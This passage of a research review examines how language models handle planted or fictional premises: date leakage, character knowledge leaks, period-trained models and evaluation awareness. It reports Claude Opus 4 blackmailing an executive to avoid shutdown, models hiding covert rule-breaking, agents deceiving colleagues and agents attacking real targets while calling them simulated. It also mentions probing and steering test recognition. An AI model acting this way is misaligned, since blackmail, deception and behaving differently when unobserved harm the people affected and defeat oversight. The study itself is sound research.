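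Telling a model to reason is also different from training it to reason. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused the questions but gave four options instead of two for those about consequences. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the instruction lowered GPT-4o's success rate on the consequence questions from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. Having it instead restate the pretended date in one sentence before answering raised the rate to 64.6 percent. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern less strongly, and the step-by-step instruction made almost no difference for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

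Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the steps brings up later facts. In one of their examples, a model pretending that its knowledge ends in 2020 is asked whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender. The model wrote that the country's legislature had passed the Bitcoin law in June 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered no, which is correct for 2020. In the Metaculus experiment, by contrast, later knowledge affected the forecasts without appearing in the traces.

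The format of the question also matters a lot. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14 percent of the consequences in one study and about 50 percent in the other, so neither number should be treated as a measure of how often the model leaks in general. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B to pretend the date was up to nine years before each of 900 historical events and say whether the event had ever occurred. Success rose from 67 percent with no gap between the pretended date and the event to 75 percent with a nine-year gap. But the right answer was always no, so a model that answered no every time would have scored perfectly.

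### Stories set in the future

Some earlier researchers used fiction to get forecasts. In spring 2023, the training data behind ChatGPT ended in September 2021, and Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, asked it about events in 2022. Sometimes they asked directly. Sometimes they asked for a scene in which a family watches the 2022 Academy Awards and the presenter reads out the nominees and announces the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times. GPT-4 named the real winner this often:

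| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of this difference comes from refusals. When asked directly, GPT-4 often declined to answer or named several people. This happened about three-quarters of the time for Best Actor. When it named one person, it chose the winner, Will Smith, in 19 of 26 cases (73 percent). For Best Actress, it chose the winner in 13 of about 60 such answers (22 percent). Both percentages are still below those for stories, so the story may have done more than get around the refusals, but its effect was much smaller than the difference in the table.

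It is odd that the model chose Troy Kotsur as Best Supporting Actor every time, because the Oscars were still six months away when its training data ended and a good forecast would have given other actors some chance. The story may have brought out the model's single most likely answer each time, or some later text may have been in the training data. Pham and Cunningham checked for later data by asking about events such as winning lottery numbers, which the model got wrong, but the training data could still have included a few later articles about films. Fiction alone didn't guarantee a good prediction, since GPT-3.5 wrote the same scene and gave the award to J. K. Simmons 83 percent of the time.

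Both models refused every direct request for inflation and unemployment figures, but they wrote a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, looks back from October 2022 on each month's figures. GPT-4's inflation numbers were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. When the speaker was instead an unnamed economics professor giving a lecture, the figures were worse, although the months and the data were nearly the same.

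One version of the speech comes close to a planted observation. Pham and Cunningham added to the prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. GPT-4's inflation figures became lower and less accurate. An embargo on a major oil producer should push prices up, so the model either failed to apply the premise to its prediction or was influenced by something else, perhaps the idea that central bankers sound reassuring. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 took the invasion for fiction. The invasion was real, but data from 2021 could not have confirmed it.

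Word associations may also explain what models of that period did. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) found that five language models could override their world knowledge when a sentence began with a counterfactual premise, but most seemed to do so largely by following simple word cues. A premise that mentions vegetarian cats makes "carrots" a more likely next word, whether or not the model has inferred what such cats would eat.

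Pham and Cunningham repeated their experiments in May 2024, after OpenAI had extended GPT-4's training data to December 2023, so the model now had the answers. It named *Coda* as Best Picture every time in the story, but only 2 percent of the time when the prompt asked directly which film was most likely to win. Evidently, the same knowledge can determine what the model writes in a story and have almost no effect on its direct answer, so a researcher who uses only one type of prompt could easily be misled about leakage.

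### Characters who shouldn't know

Role-playing raises the same difficulty, because a character usually knows less than the model playing it. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. They asked each character whether it had heard of something outside its time or world. In a separate run, they asked a multiple-choice question about the same thing, where the right choice was to decline to answer. GPT-4o correctly denied knowledge 91.3 percent of the time but declined the factual question only 18.9 percent of the time. The figures were 86.9 and 45.2 percent for GPT-5.5, and 94.0 and 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These three models usually recognized the limits of the character's knowledge but often ignored them when answering the factual question, though the multiple-choice format may exaggerate the problem because it invites an answer.

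Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, used free conversation and a better control for guessing. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish where somebody has hidden a mirror. The character standing nearby doesn't speak the language, and a companion wants to know what the mechanics were talking about. Every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The measure is

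leak = share of replies that mention the scene's own fact − share that mention its twin's fact.

A model that guesses will mention both equally often and score zero. Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 percentage points for speech in a foreign language and 72 points for speech out of earshot. Most of them gave the right answer when Zhang asked separately whether the character could follow the speech. One character said it couldn't understand the speech, then said what it was about: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

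Most of the strongest commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol leaked by no more than 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 by no more than 5.4, and both still used information that the character was allowed to have. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked by 26 points in the foreign-language test, but only by 3 when it reasoned for longer. A model can therefore have a fact in its input and keep it out of what a character says. This ability is fragile in some models. Changing the layout of the scene's data raised the leak in Google's Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and a combination of such changes raised it in Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

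Zhang suggests that the models learned this habit from fiction, where narrators often translate foreign speech for the reader. When a model wrote the line as the scene's author rather than as the character, it leaked almost as much, which fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it. The reliable fix was to remove the hidden fact from the model's input, which reduced the leaks to zero, but that isn't possible for facts a model learned in training. A forbidden fact in the prompt is also much easier to identify than five years of shipping news scattered through the training data, so these good results may not carry over to planted observations.

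### Models that really don't know

The surest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is not to train it on later text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely and that 2026 will have steamships and railroads. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which is about half Talkie's size and was trained on text from before the First World War. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several more such models, including ChronoGPT, a family with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

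These models have some information from after their cutoffs. Talkie has some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to recent volumes of a series that began before 1913. Such leaks are rare, and in their tests no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9 percent of later events. But a model with poor recall will show few leaks, and these models also failed to recall many events from before their cutoffs. By a strict standard, TypewriterLM recalled at most 6.2 percent of those earlier events, and Talkie recalled 34.5 percent.

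Researchers can measure leakage without asking a model to pretend, by comparing yearly versions of it. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares how two versions score a news headline about a company. One version's training data end the year before the headline, and the other's run up to 2024. If the difference between their scores predicts how the company's shares will move, the later version is benefiting from hindsight. In one family of 4-billion-parameter models, the difference predicted these moves strongly.

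Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that prompting a modern model with examples of old prose didn't produce a consistent period style. After further training on such prose, a model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. In *Chronologic*, by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probabilities they assigned to various answers, but commercial models wrote better answers of their own. It therefore seems better to compare ignorant and knowledgeable models by the probabilities they assign than by the articles they write.

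### Telling the failures apart

A wrong prediction inside a false premise can have at least three causes, which push the answer in different directions. The planted page from 2010 about the loss of the Panama Canal can serve as an example.

A model that rejects the premise writes about the actual world. Its article from 2015 has ships passing through the canal, or calls the report of an earthquake a hoax. With leakage, the model writes as if the canal is gone, but facts from the real 2015 still bias its other predictions toward what actually happened. Story conventions pull the prediction away from both the actual world and what would plausibly follow from the premise. The article contains no canal and no leaked facts, but a great shipping family goes bankrupt and its heir disappears at sea.

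Many tests can't distinguish the first two. If a model told to answer from the standpoint of 2018 gives 2021 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, it may have rejected the premise, or it may have accepted the premise and leaked later knowledge. A second question about the premise helps separate these cases, such as whether there has been a pandemic as of 2018. A model that answers yes has rejected the premise, while one that answers no but still gives 2021 has leaked. Han and colleagues and Zhang both asked separate questions of this kind, so their results point to leakage rather than a failure to understand the role.

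A model's reliance on story conventions is harder to detect, because a dramatic prediction is sometimes right. Alongside the dramatic questions, researchers need many dull ones, such as whether the tonnage through Los Angeles changed by more than 5 percent or whether the canal's insurers paid within two years. If a model is accurate on these but gives wars and bankruptcies too high a probability, it is probably following the conventions of disaster novels. A model that is bad at shipping economics should do badly on the dull questions too.

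### A test of recognition itself

In all the experiments with pretended dates, the model was told from the start to pretend, so they can't show how its predictions would change if it took the premise to be real. Testing this requires keeping the premise fixed and varying only how obviously invented the premise looks.

The most convenient premises for this are true ones. Suppose a major port closed a month after a model's training data ended. The model can't know whether a report of the closure is genuine, and the researcher can present the same report in several ways:

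- as an ordinary newspaper page with a plausible byline
- as the same page with small mistakes, such as the wrong day of the week
- as the same page in a file labeled as sample text for testing language models

Every version ends with the same request to predict what would follow if the report were true. The port really did close, so the researcher can score the predictions against what happened next. It closed after the training data ended, so the predictions can't draw on later facts from that data. If the scores get worse as the page looks more invented, a likely cause is that the model is taking the report for fiction.

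In a separate run, the researcher checks that the presentation changes the model's suspicion by asking it how likely the page is to be genuine. If the suspicion does change, a model that predicts faithfully will still make the same prediction for every version, but one that blends invented and genuine cases will not.

The mistakes on the page could also worsen the predictions by making the author seem careless. The model may then continue the text carelessly, whether or not it treats the report as true. The researcher can check this by putting the same mistakes around a report of facts the model has already learned. If the predictions get worse there too, the cause isn't suspicion that the report is false.

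Around 200 independent questions would usually be enough for the test to detect an average worsening of 0.02 in the Brier score, if switching from the ordinary page to the labeled file typically changes a question's score by about 0.1 in either direction.

True premises can't show what a model does when it has firm knowledge that the premise is false. For that, the researcher needs to compare it with a model that lacks the knowledge. Levine and colleagues have built a suitable pair, Talkie and a "modern twin" that has the same architecture but was trained on text from the web. The Panama Canal opened in 1914, so both models were trained on text about it. An invented page from March 1931 reporting the canal's destruction would contradict much of the twin's training data but nothing in Talkie's intended training data. The researcher could give both models the page and ask for the probability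 that various things had happened by 1935. If the twin's answers are closer to the real 1935 than Talkie's, that suggests leakage. If they are more dramatic, story conventions are a better explanation.

The two models differ in more than their knowledge of the canal. The twin does better on general tests, and removing questions that make no sense in 1930 closes only about half the gap. The researcher should therefore first find kinds of questions on which the two do equally well when nothing is planted. Consecutive yearly versions of one model would match more closely, since they are trained on mostly the same text, but these models tend to be small.

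Both parts of the test should include questions inside the scenario and outside it. For questions inside the scenario, the model continues the newspaper or writes the later trade-journal article, and the researcher counts how often each event occurs over many samples. For those outside it, the model gives a probability directly. The results for *Coda* show that the sampled frequencies and the stated probabilities can differ widely. The researcher should also test a base model, because an assistant may object to the page when asked about it directly but continue it without raising the objection.

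Researchers have already carried out several parts of this design. Li and colleagues compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance, and Pham and Cunningham compared stories with direct questions. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a way to measure what a model has memorized about an outcome, by giving it only a company and a date and asking which way the shares moved. Zhang's study is the closest to the design here. It held the hidden fact fixed and varied the format around it, but the changes weren't meant to make the scene look more or less fictional. Levine and colleagues used the modern twin only to compare general ability.

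None of these experiments varied how invented a premise looked while keeping the premise the same, and none compared dull consequences with dramatic ones. The first of these tests would be easy to run with true premises. It needs a model whose training data ended some months ago and a few hundred news reports from after that date, each changed to give the wrong day of the week.

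## When the model is choosing, not only predicting

In the experiments with pretend dates, models mostly had to give facts and forecasts. Assistants also send emails, run code and turn down requests that look harmful. These actions are partly choices, and a model that recognizes a scenario as invented can choose differently even if it still predicts correctly what would happen in the scenario.

Suppose a shipping company's assistant can give orders to a ship, and it reads the planted newspaper page about the loss of the Panama Canal. If the page is genuine, sending the ship another way at once saves the company $5 million. If the page is invented, the detour wastes $1 million. With r as the probability that the page is invented, the detour is worth on average

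(1 − r) × 5 − r × 1 = 5 − 6r million dollars.

On average, the detour gains $2 million if r is 0.5 and loses $0.7 million if r is 0.95, so an assistant with the first value should order it and an assistant with the second should not. The two may agree completely about what a lost canal would do to shipping. Someone who sees only their orders can't tell whether the second assistant has stopped predicting what would happen or has only stopped acting as it would if the page were real. In Nichols and Stich's basement scene, the student who dialed 911 without letting the call go through still had a good idea of what she would do about a burglar, even though she didn't do all of it.

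Most of the evidence about how recognizing a scenario as fictional affects a model's choices comes from safety tests, in which researchers stage a situation and watch whether the model misbehaves. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition could make the model more likely to go along with a harmful request, because nobody gets hurt in a staged scenario, or more likely to refuse, because somebody may be grading the answer.

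### Blackmail, refusals and correlation

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In one version, the model was instructed to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was in a test.

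Claude's verdict on whether the scenario was real was clearly a good guide to what it would do, but that doesn't show that changing the verdict would have changed the action. Claude wrote its verdict and chose its action in the same run, so the influence could go either way. It may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or reasoning that is already drifting toward blackmail may lead it to write that the stakes are real. A third factor could also cause both, such as how much attention Claude happens to pay to the odd details in the emails during a given run.

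The gap doesn't appear in every model either. When the UK AI Security Institute ran a blackmail scenario from the same work on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model (one with freely downloadable parameters), the model blackmailed about as often whether or not it mentioned a test. Asking about tests may also create some of the suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never mention a test in such scenarios, and that even capable models stop mentioning one without instructions to reflect on their own thinking.

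There is much more data on refusals of harmful requests. Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) examined reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, the paper found that 3 to 6 percent of attempts mentioned a possible test, and that these attempts ended in refusal 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others. Even if both of the highest figures applied to the same model, the mentions would raise its overall refusal rate by only about 0.06 × 18 = 1.1 points. The inflation could be larger if the model also suspects a test in many of the other attempts without writing it down.

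Differences between requests can also produce a gap like this, even if the suspicion has no effect. Suppose a model gets each of two requests 1,000 times. It refuses a blatant request for bomb instructions 90 percent of the time and mentions a test in 200 attempts. It refuses an ambiguous chemistry question 30 percent of the time and mentions a test in 20 attempts. Suppose mentioning a test makes no difference to either refusal rate. Across both requests, the model still refuses 85 percent of the attempts that mention a test (186 of 220), compared with 57 percent of the rest (1,014 of 1,780).

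*Tracing eval awareness emergence* therefore compares attempts at the same request. It studies OLMo 3, a model whose developers released many intermediate versions. The remaining gap varied a lot from version to version, with a rough upward trend during reinforcement learning. This comparison removes the difference between bombs and chemistry questions, but two attempts can still differ in other ways before either mentions a test.

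### Writing the suspicion into a trace

The barometer example applies here. Someone who reads many traces learns

P(refusal | the trace mentions a test),

while someone who edits the traces learns

P(refusal | do(the trace mentions a test)).

To edit a trace, a researcher cuts it at some point, adds or removes a sentence about being tested, and lets the model continue from there.

Aranguri and Bloom did this with Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, a set of harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards. They compared continuations that started just before a sentence about testing with ones that started just after it. Aranguri later wrote in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* that these sentences had caused the model to refuse more often.

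Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, edited traces to study covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. After they gave OpenAI's o3 extra training against such behavior, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the traces often mentioned tests, so the model might have been behaving well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described the edits in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Removing this suspicion from the traces made covert actions more common, and inserting it made them rarer.

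Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (May 2026) ran a much broader test and found very little. They used eight open-weight reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5, and four sets of 500 questions each. One set measured how harmful the answers were, and another whether the model chose a misaligned action where it would have been useful. The other two contained moral dilemmas and political statements. The researchers compared runs in three ways:

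- They ran every model ten times on each question and compared the runs that mentioned a test with those that didn't.
- They inserted a sentence about being tested, either at the very start of a trace or about a third of the way through. As a control, they inserted sentences in which the model reflects on its own thinking but doesn't mention a test.
- They cut traces just before the first mention of a test and sampled new continuations until one contained no mention. The control continuations started just after the mention.

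They measured changes with Cohen's ω. If a share qᵢ of answers falls into category i in one condition and a share pᵢ in the other, then

ω = √( Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ ).

By convention, an ω of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 is a medium one. If two answers start out equally common, an ω of 0.06 is a shift of three percentage points.

Inserting the sentence a third of the way through never produced an ω above 0.06 in the pooled results, and removing it never produced one above 0.12. Among unedited runs, those that mentioned a test differed from the others by at most 3.7 points. The misaligned choices didn't change noticeably in any model or condition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the edits as having "at most small effects".

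Sentences at the very start of a trace mattered more. On the political statements, they moved answers 11.3 points toward taking no position (ω = 0.27), while the same sentences placed a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues suggest that the models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterward.

### Why the results disagree

Aranguri and Bloom's experiment and Knecht and colleagues' both included Kimi K2.5, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. The requests probably matter more. Knecht and colleagues used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), and the models gave few harmful answers to begin with. If a model complies with only 2 percent of harmful requests, suspicion can lower that rate by at most two percentage points, whereas compliance on Fortress has much more room to fall.

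The averages also hide differences between models. Most of the shift on safety came from one model, Qwen3-32B. On the political statements, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved 26.1 points toward left-leaning answers while other models moved toward taking no position, so the shifts partly canceled out in the average.

A more basic problem is that the edits change what a trace mentions but may not change whether the model recognizes a test. Knecht and colleagues often reached their limit of 20 attempts when trying to get a continuation that didn't mention a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's traces just before the suspicious sentence, and 66 percent of the continuations soon expressed the same kind of suspicion.

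Aranguri's later work on Kimi K2.5 supports this explanation. At the end of each sentence in a trace, Aranguri calculated the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" next. On Fortress, this probability was nearly the same in runs that mentioned a test and runs that didn't. Whether a run mentioned a test explained 0.4 percent of the variation in the scores, while whether the request had produced any mention in 100 runs explained 24.9 percent. So for a given request, whether the suspicion appears in a particular trace is mostly chance, and deleting the sentence probably leaves the model about as suspicious as before.

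Unwritten recognition of a test can be measured in models trained to show it in some other way. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data it handles) more often when a coding task looked like a test. They then resampled the traces of one such model until no detectable mention of testing remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like tasks, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3 points. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* describes similar models that put nearly all of their recognition into words unless they had to answer at once. The amount of recognition that goes unwritten therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and it may be quite different in models that weren't trained to react to tests.

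A model can also write about tests out of habit. At the end of OLMo 3's pretraining, only about 1.2 percent of its traces mentioned a test. Its developers then trained it to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. In a large sample of safety-related requests, 21 percent of the DeepSeek-R1 traces mentioned a test, so some of OLMo's mentions of tests were probably copied. Copying can't explain all of them, because they became about one and a half times as common during later reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports similar growth in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at improving their capabilities.

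The experiments that edit traces are good evidence about how a written suspicion affects the rest of an answer. It has some effect for Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, and very little for most models on most of Knecht and colleagues' questions. The experiments are much weaker evidence about recognition, which is what matters for planted observations.

### Harmless because hypothetical, or a test of safety

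A generic sentence about testing may also have a small average effect because different kinds of recognition push in opposite directions.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 150 pairs of harmful tasks. One task in a pair might ask for a forged transcript from Stanford University, and the other for a forged transcript from "Test University". All three models they tested did the hypothetical task more often:

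| Model | Real name | Hypothetical name |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 20.8% |

A model could reasonably treat the two requests differently without suspecting that the scenario is fictional, because a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful even if the person asking for it is serious.

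The traces show more directly that models sometimes conclude that a request is harmless because it is hypothetical. In one, the model noted that the request concerned a fake blog, "so it's safe to create it in the scenario". In another, Qwen3 decided that a false product endorsement by the actor Dwayne Johnson was a hypothetical example, then wrote it and added a note that it was fictional. In other traces, models reasoned that the user might be checking whether they would refuse, and took that as a reason to "stay firm". Test awareness apparently doesn't change behavior in one consistent way. Steering the models' internal activity toward it made all three comply more, but steering away from it lowered compliance in two models and roughly doubled it in Qwen3.

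Zhuang and Aranguri distinguished two kinds of suspicion within evaluation awareness. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 Fortress requests that produced the most mentions of testing. Then they sorted the runs by what each trace described the user as testing.

| What the trace mentions | Share of attempts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of what the model can do | 10.4% | 42.6% |
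| A test of what the model will refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, but not of what | 4.0% | 77.2% |

When the model thought the user was testing its abilities, it refused only somewhat more often than when it mentioned no test. When it thought the user was testing its safety, it refused about four times out of five. These are correlations, and the requests differ between the rows, so Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences into traces that had mentioned no test. A sentence about testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions led to 21.9 points more compliance than one about testing its ability to refuse. Ten of the eleven inserted sentences moved the answers in the expected direction. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same tendency.

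Recognizing that a scenario is fictional may have little to do with suspecting a test. For Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, the probability of writing "The user might be testing" had a correlation of 0.59 with the probability of "This is clearly a test", but only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario". Requests that made the model more likely to write about tests were hardly more likely to make it write about fiction. This result comes from one model and one set of requests, but it's a good reason not to assume that results about tests also apply to novels, thought experiments or planted newspaper pages.

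A model can also notice that its surroundings are artificial without concluding anything about their purpose. *Why did my model do that?* calls this simulation awareness and considers it less of a problem, since a model that doesn't know what a test measures can't adjust its behavior to pass. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) counted both kinds of awareness in a simulated office. Two employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, and each has asked friends to keep her refusal private. One of them has to join his project. Their AI agents must negotiate the assignment, and a colleague's agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent can be honest, protect the secret or get its employee the other project, but it can't do all three.

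Across 70 runs with seven open-weight models, 26 percent of the 350 agents treated the situation, the people or the data as made up. Another 11 percent noticed only that the environment ran like a simulation, usually because the clock moved forward with each action. Among Alice's and Carol's agents, 34 of the 41 that thought the situation was made up deceived their colleagues (83 percent), compared with 66 of the 89 that mentioned neither fiction nor simulation (74 percent).

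Most of this difference comes from which models were suspicious. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 31 of the 41 suspicious agents, and they deceived at similar rates whether or not they were suspicious. One deceived in 15 of 16 cases with suspicion and 3 of 4 without, and the other in 11 of 15 and 4 of 5. Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect of suspicion but not a modest one. Many of the suspicious agents had decided that the office was invented and still negotiated much as the others did.

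### Explaining away the evidence

In the simulated office, 58 of the 90 agents that thought the situation was made up doubted the people, the world or the data. They often blamed an odd detail on whoever had written the scenario, a habit that bears directly on prediction. One agent noticed something strange and wrote that it "might just be a scenario-writing quirk".

In a real office, a message with an impossible time might mean that someone has altered the records. An agent that attributes the time to careless writing ignores evidence about the world it is supposed to reason in. The same mistake could affect predictions based on the planted page about the Panama Canal. Suppose the page also mentions that Costa Rica's ports are closed. A faithful predictor infers a wider earthquake, with consequences for shipping along the whole coast. A model that attributes the detail to the author's liking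 for disasters may leave those consequences out, even if it follows the headline premise perfectly. Recognizing that a page is fictional could therefore make a prediction worse by leading the model to discount evidence in the page. Taraz and colleagues didn't measure how often this led their agents to wrong conclusions.

The same habit does more harm when the evidence is real. When Gemini 3 rejected the correct date in November 2025, the result was mainly an irritating conversation. Agents that act on the internet can do much more harm. Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute on agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation. These agents explained away evidence that they were dealing with the real internet and real people.

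The agents in such cases may not believe what they write. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* discusses agents that attacked real targets while describing them as simulated, which is a convenient belief for an agent whose task is to break into something. The paper argues that there is reason to doubt the agents' sincerity, since earlier models also stated convenient falsehoods when this seemed to help them finish a task.

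Even a sincere, well-founded belief wouldn't settle what the agent should do. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that a server is part of an exercise. Breaking in gains 1 unit if the agent is right and does 500 units of damage if the server is real. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500, or about −4, so the agent should stop and ask. The agent has to weigh r and the damage it would do if wrong, whereas the researcher wants r to have no influence on a prediction from a stated premise. Training a model to ignore its suspicions everywhere would improve its forecasts about the canal but also make it easier to fool with a forged order to divert a ship.

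### Asking for the forecast and the choice separately

These studies measured refusals, stated opinions and actions, not the accuracy of forecasts. A refusal contains no prediction to score, and opinions on politics and moral dilemmas can't be checked against an outcome. The small effects Knecht and colleagues found are therefore only mildly reassuring about planted observations, and the large gap in the blackmail runs is only mildly worrying.

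The mechanisms behind the larger effects also have little effect on a question about freight rates. Deciding that a request is harmless, or that it tests safety, matters when the model has a reason to refuse, and it has none when asked for an article on container shipping. A model that suspects a test of its forecasting ability might try harder, or it might look for the answer that the examiner seems to want. With the textbook on superhuman AI from the year 4000, the model is more likely to refuse, or to give a deliberately weaker answer because it considers the material dangerous. A reader could easily mistake either response for an inability to imagine what the textbook would contain.

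Researchers could separate choosing from predicting by asking the model to do both in the same scenario. In the blackmail setup, they would ask the model to act in one group of runs. In a second group, they would show it the same emails and ask how the executive would respond to a threat, whether the company would still shut the system down, and how often an AI agent that believed the emails were real would resort to blackmail. In both groups, they would insert either a sentence about being tested or an unrelated one at the start of the trace, where such sentences seem to have the most effect.

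If the inserted suspicion changes the model's actions but not its forecasts, recognition is affecting its choice. If the forecasts change too, recognition is affecting how the model understands the scenario. The last forecast, of how often an agent that believed the emails would blackmail, can be checked against how often the model blackmails when it concludes that the situation is real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the runs it called a test and about 55 percent of the runs it called real. If it had forecast about 55 percent for the believing agent during the runs it called a test, its prediction would have been faithful even though it usually acted differently itself.

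## What internal evidence could show

Deleting a sentence about testing from a reasoning trace may leave the model just as suspicious as before. A trace that never mentions a test is also weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a model could also conclude that a page is invented without writing that down. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for that conclusion there and try to change it without editing any text.

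### Finding a direction and pushing along it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and the next layer works from these lists. A list usually contains thousands of numbers and can be treated as a point in space. The points for text that the model treats as invented may tend to lie to one side of the points for text that it treats as genuine.

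To find out which side, a researcher writes n pairs of texts that are identical except that one is labeled invented and the other genuine. Let a(x) be the activations at the last token of text x, at one chosen layer. The difference-of-means direction is

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ labeled invented) − a(xᵢ labeled genuine)].

Dividing v by its own length gives v̂, which has length 1. The score of a new text is

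s(x) = a(x) · v̂,

which means multiplying each activation by the matching number in v̂ and adding up the results. This is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's activity. A high score suggests that the model treats the text as invented.

Steering uses the same direction to change the activity while the model runs:

a′(x) = a(x) + α · m · v̂.

Here m is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward treating the text as invented, and a negative α pushes it away.

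Suppose each list has only two numbers. The lists average (4, 1) for texts labeled invented and (1, 5) for the same texts labeled genuine. Then v is (3, −4), its length is 5, and v̂ is (0.6, −0.8). A planted page with activations (5, 2) scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4. If the researcher steers with α · m = −2, the activations become (3.8, 3.6) and the score falls to −0.6.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Steering can show that changing the activations affects the output, but the change may alter more than the researcher intended. The two methods are therefore most useful together.

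### Three questions about one planted page

For the page about the loss of the Panama Canal, a researcher would want to know three things:

1. Does the model represent the scenario as invented?
2. Does changing that representation change its predictions within the scenario?
3. Does the model represent the consequences of the premise, such as ships going through Suez, and use them in its predictions?

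Three kinds of model should give different patterns of answers: one that predicts faithfully, one whose predictions get worse when it recognizes that a scenario is fictional, and one that can't work out the scenario's consequences.

| | Page represented as invented? | Effect of suppressing that representation | Consequences represented and used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful simulation | Yes | Predictions stay accurate | Yes |
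| Recognition disrupts prediction | Yes | Predictions become more accurate | Not used until recognition is suppressed |
| Plain inability | Yes or no | Predictions stay inaccurate | No, with or without steering |

In the earlier example, the right probability that freight rates would triple was 0.30, and a model that was 95 percent sure the page was invented answered 0.87. If steering lowered its suspicion to 50 percent, its answer should fall to 0.60. A faithful model would answer 0.30 before and after steering, and a model that is bad at shipping economics might answer 0.70 both times.

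An unchanged answer could also mean that the steering didn't work, so the researcher should check that steering changes something it ought to, such as the probability the model gives when asked whether the page is genuine.

Suppressing recognition might even make predictions worse. A child at a pretend tea party reasons well partly because she keeps the pretense separate from what she knows. A model pushed to treat the canal page as genuine might explain away later reports of ships by inferring that engineers had quickly rebuilt the canal.

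### Signs of recognition

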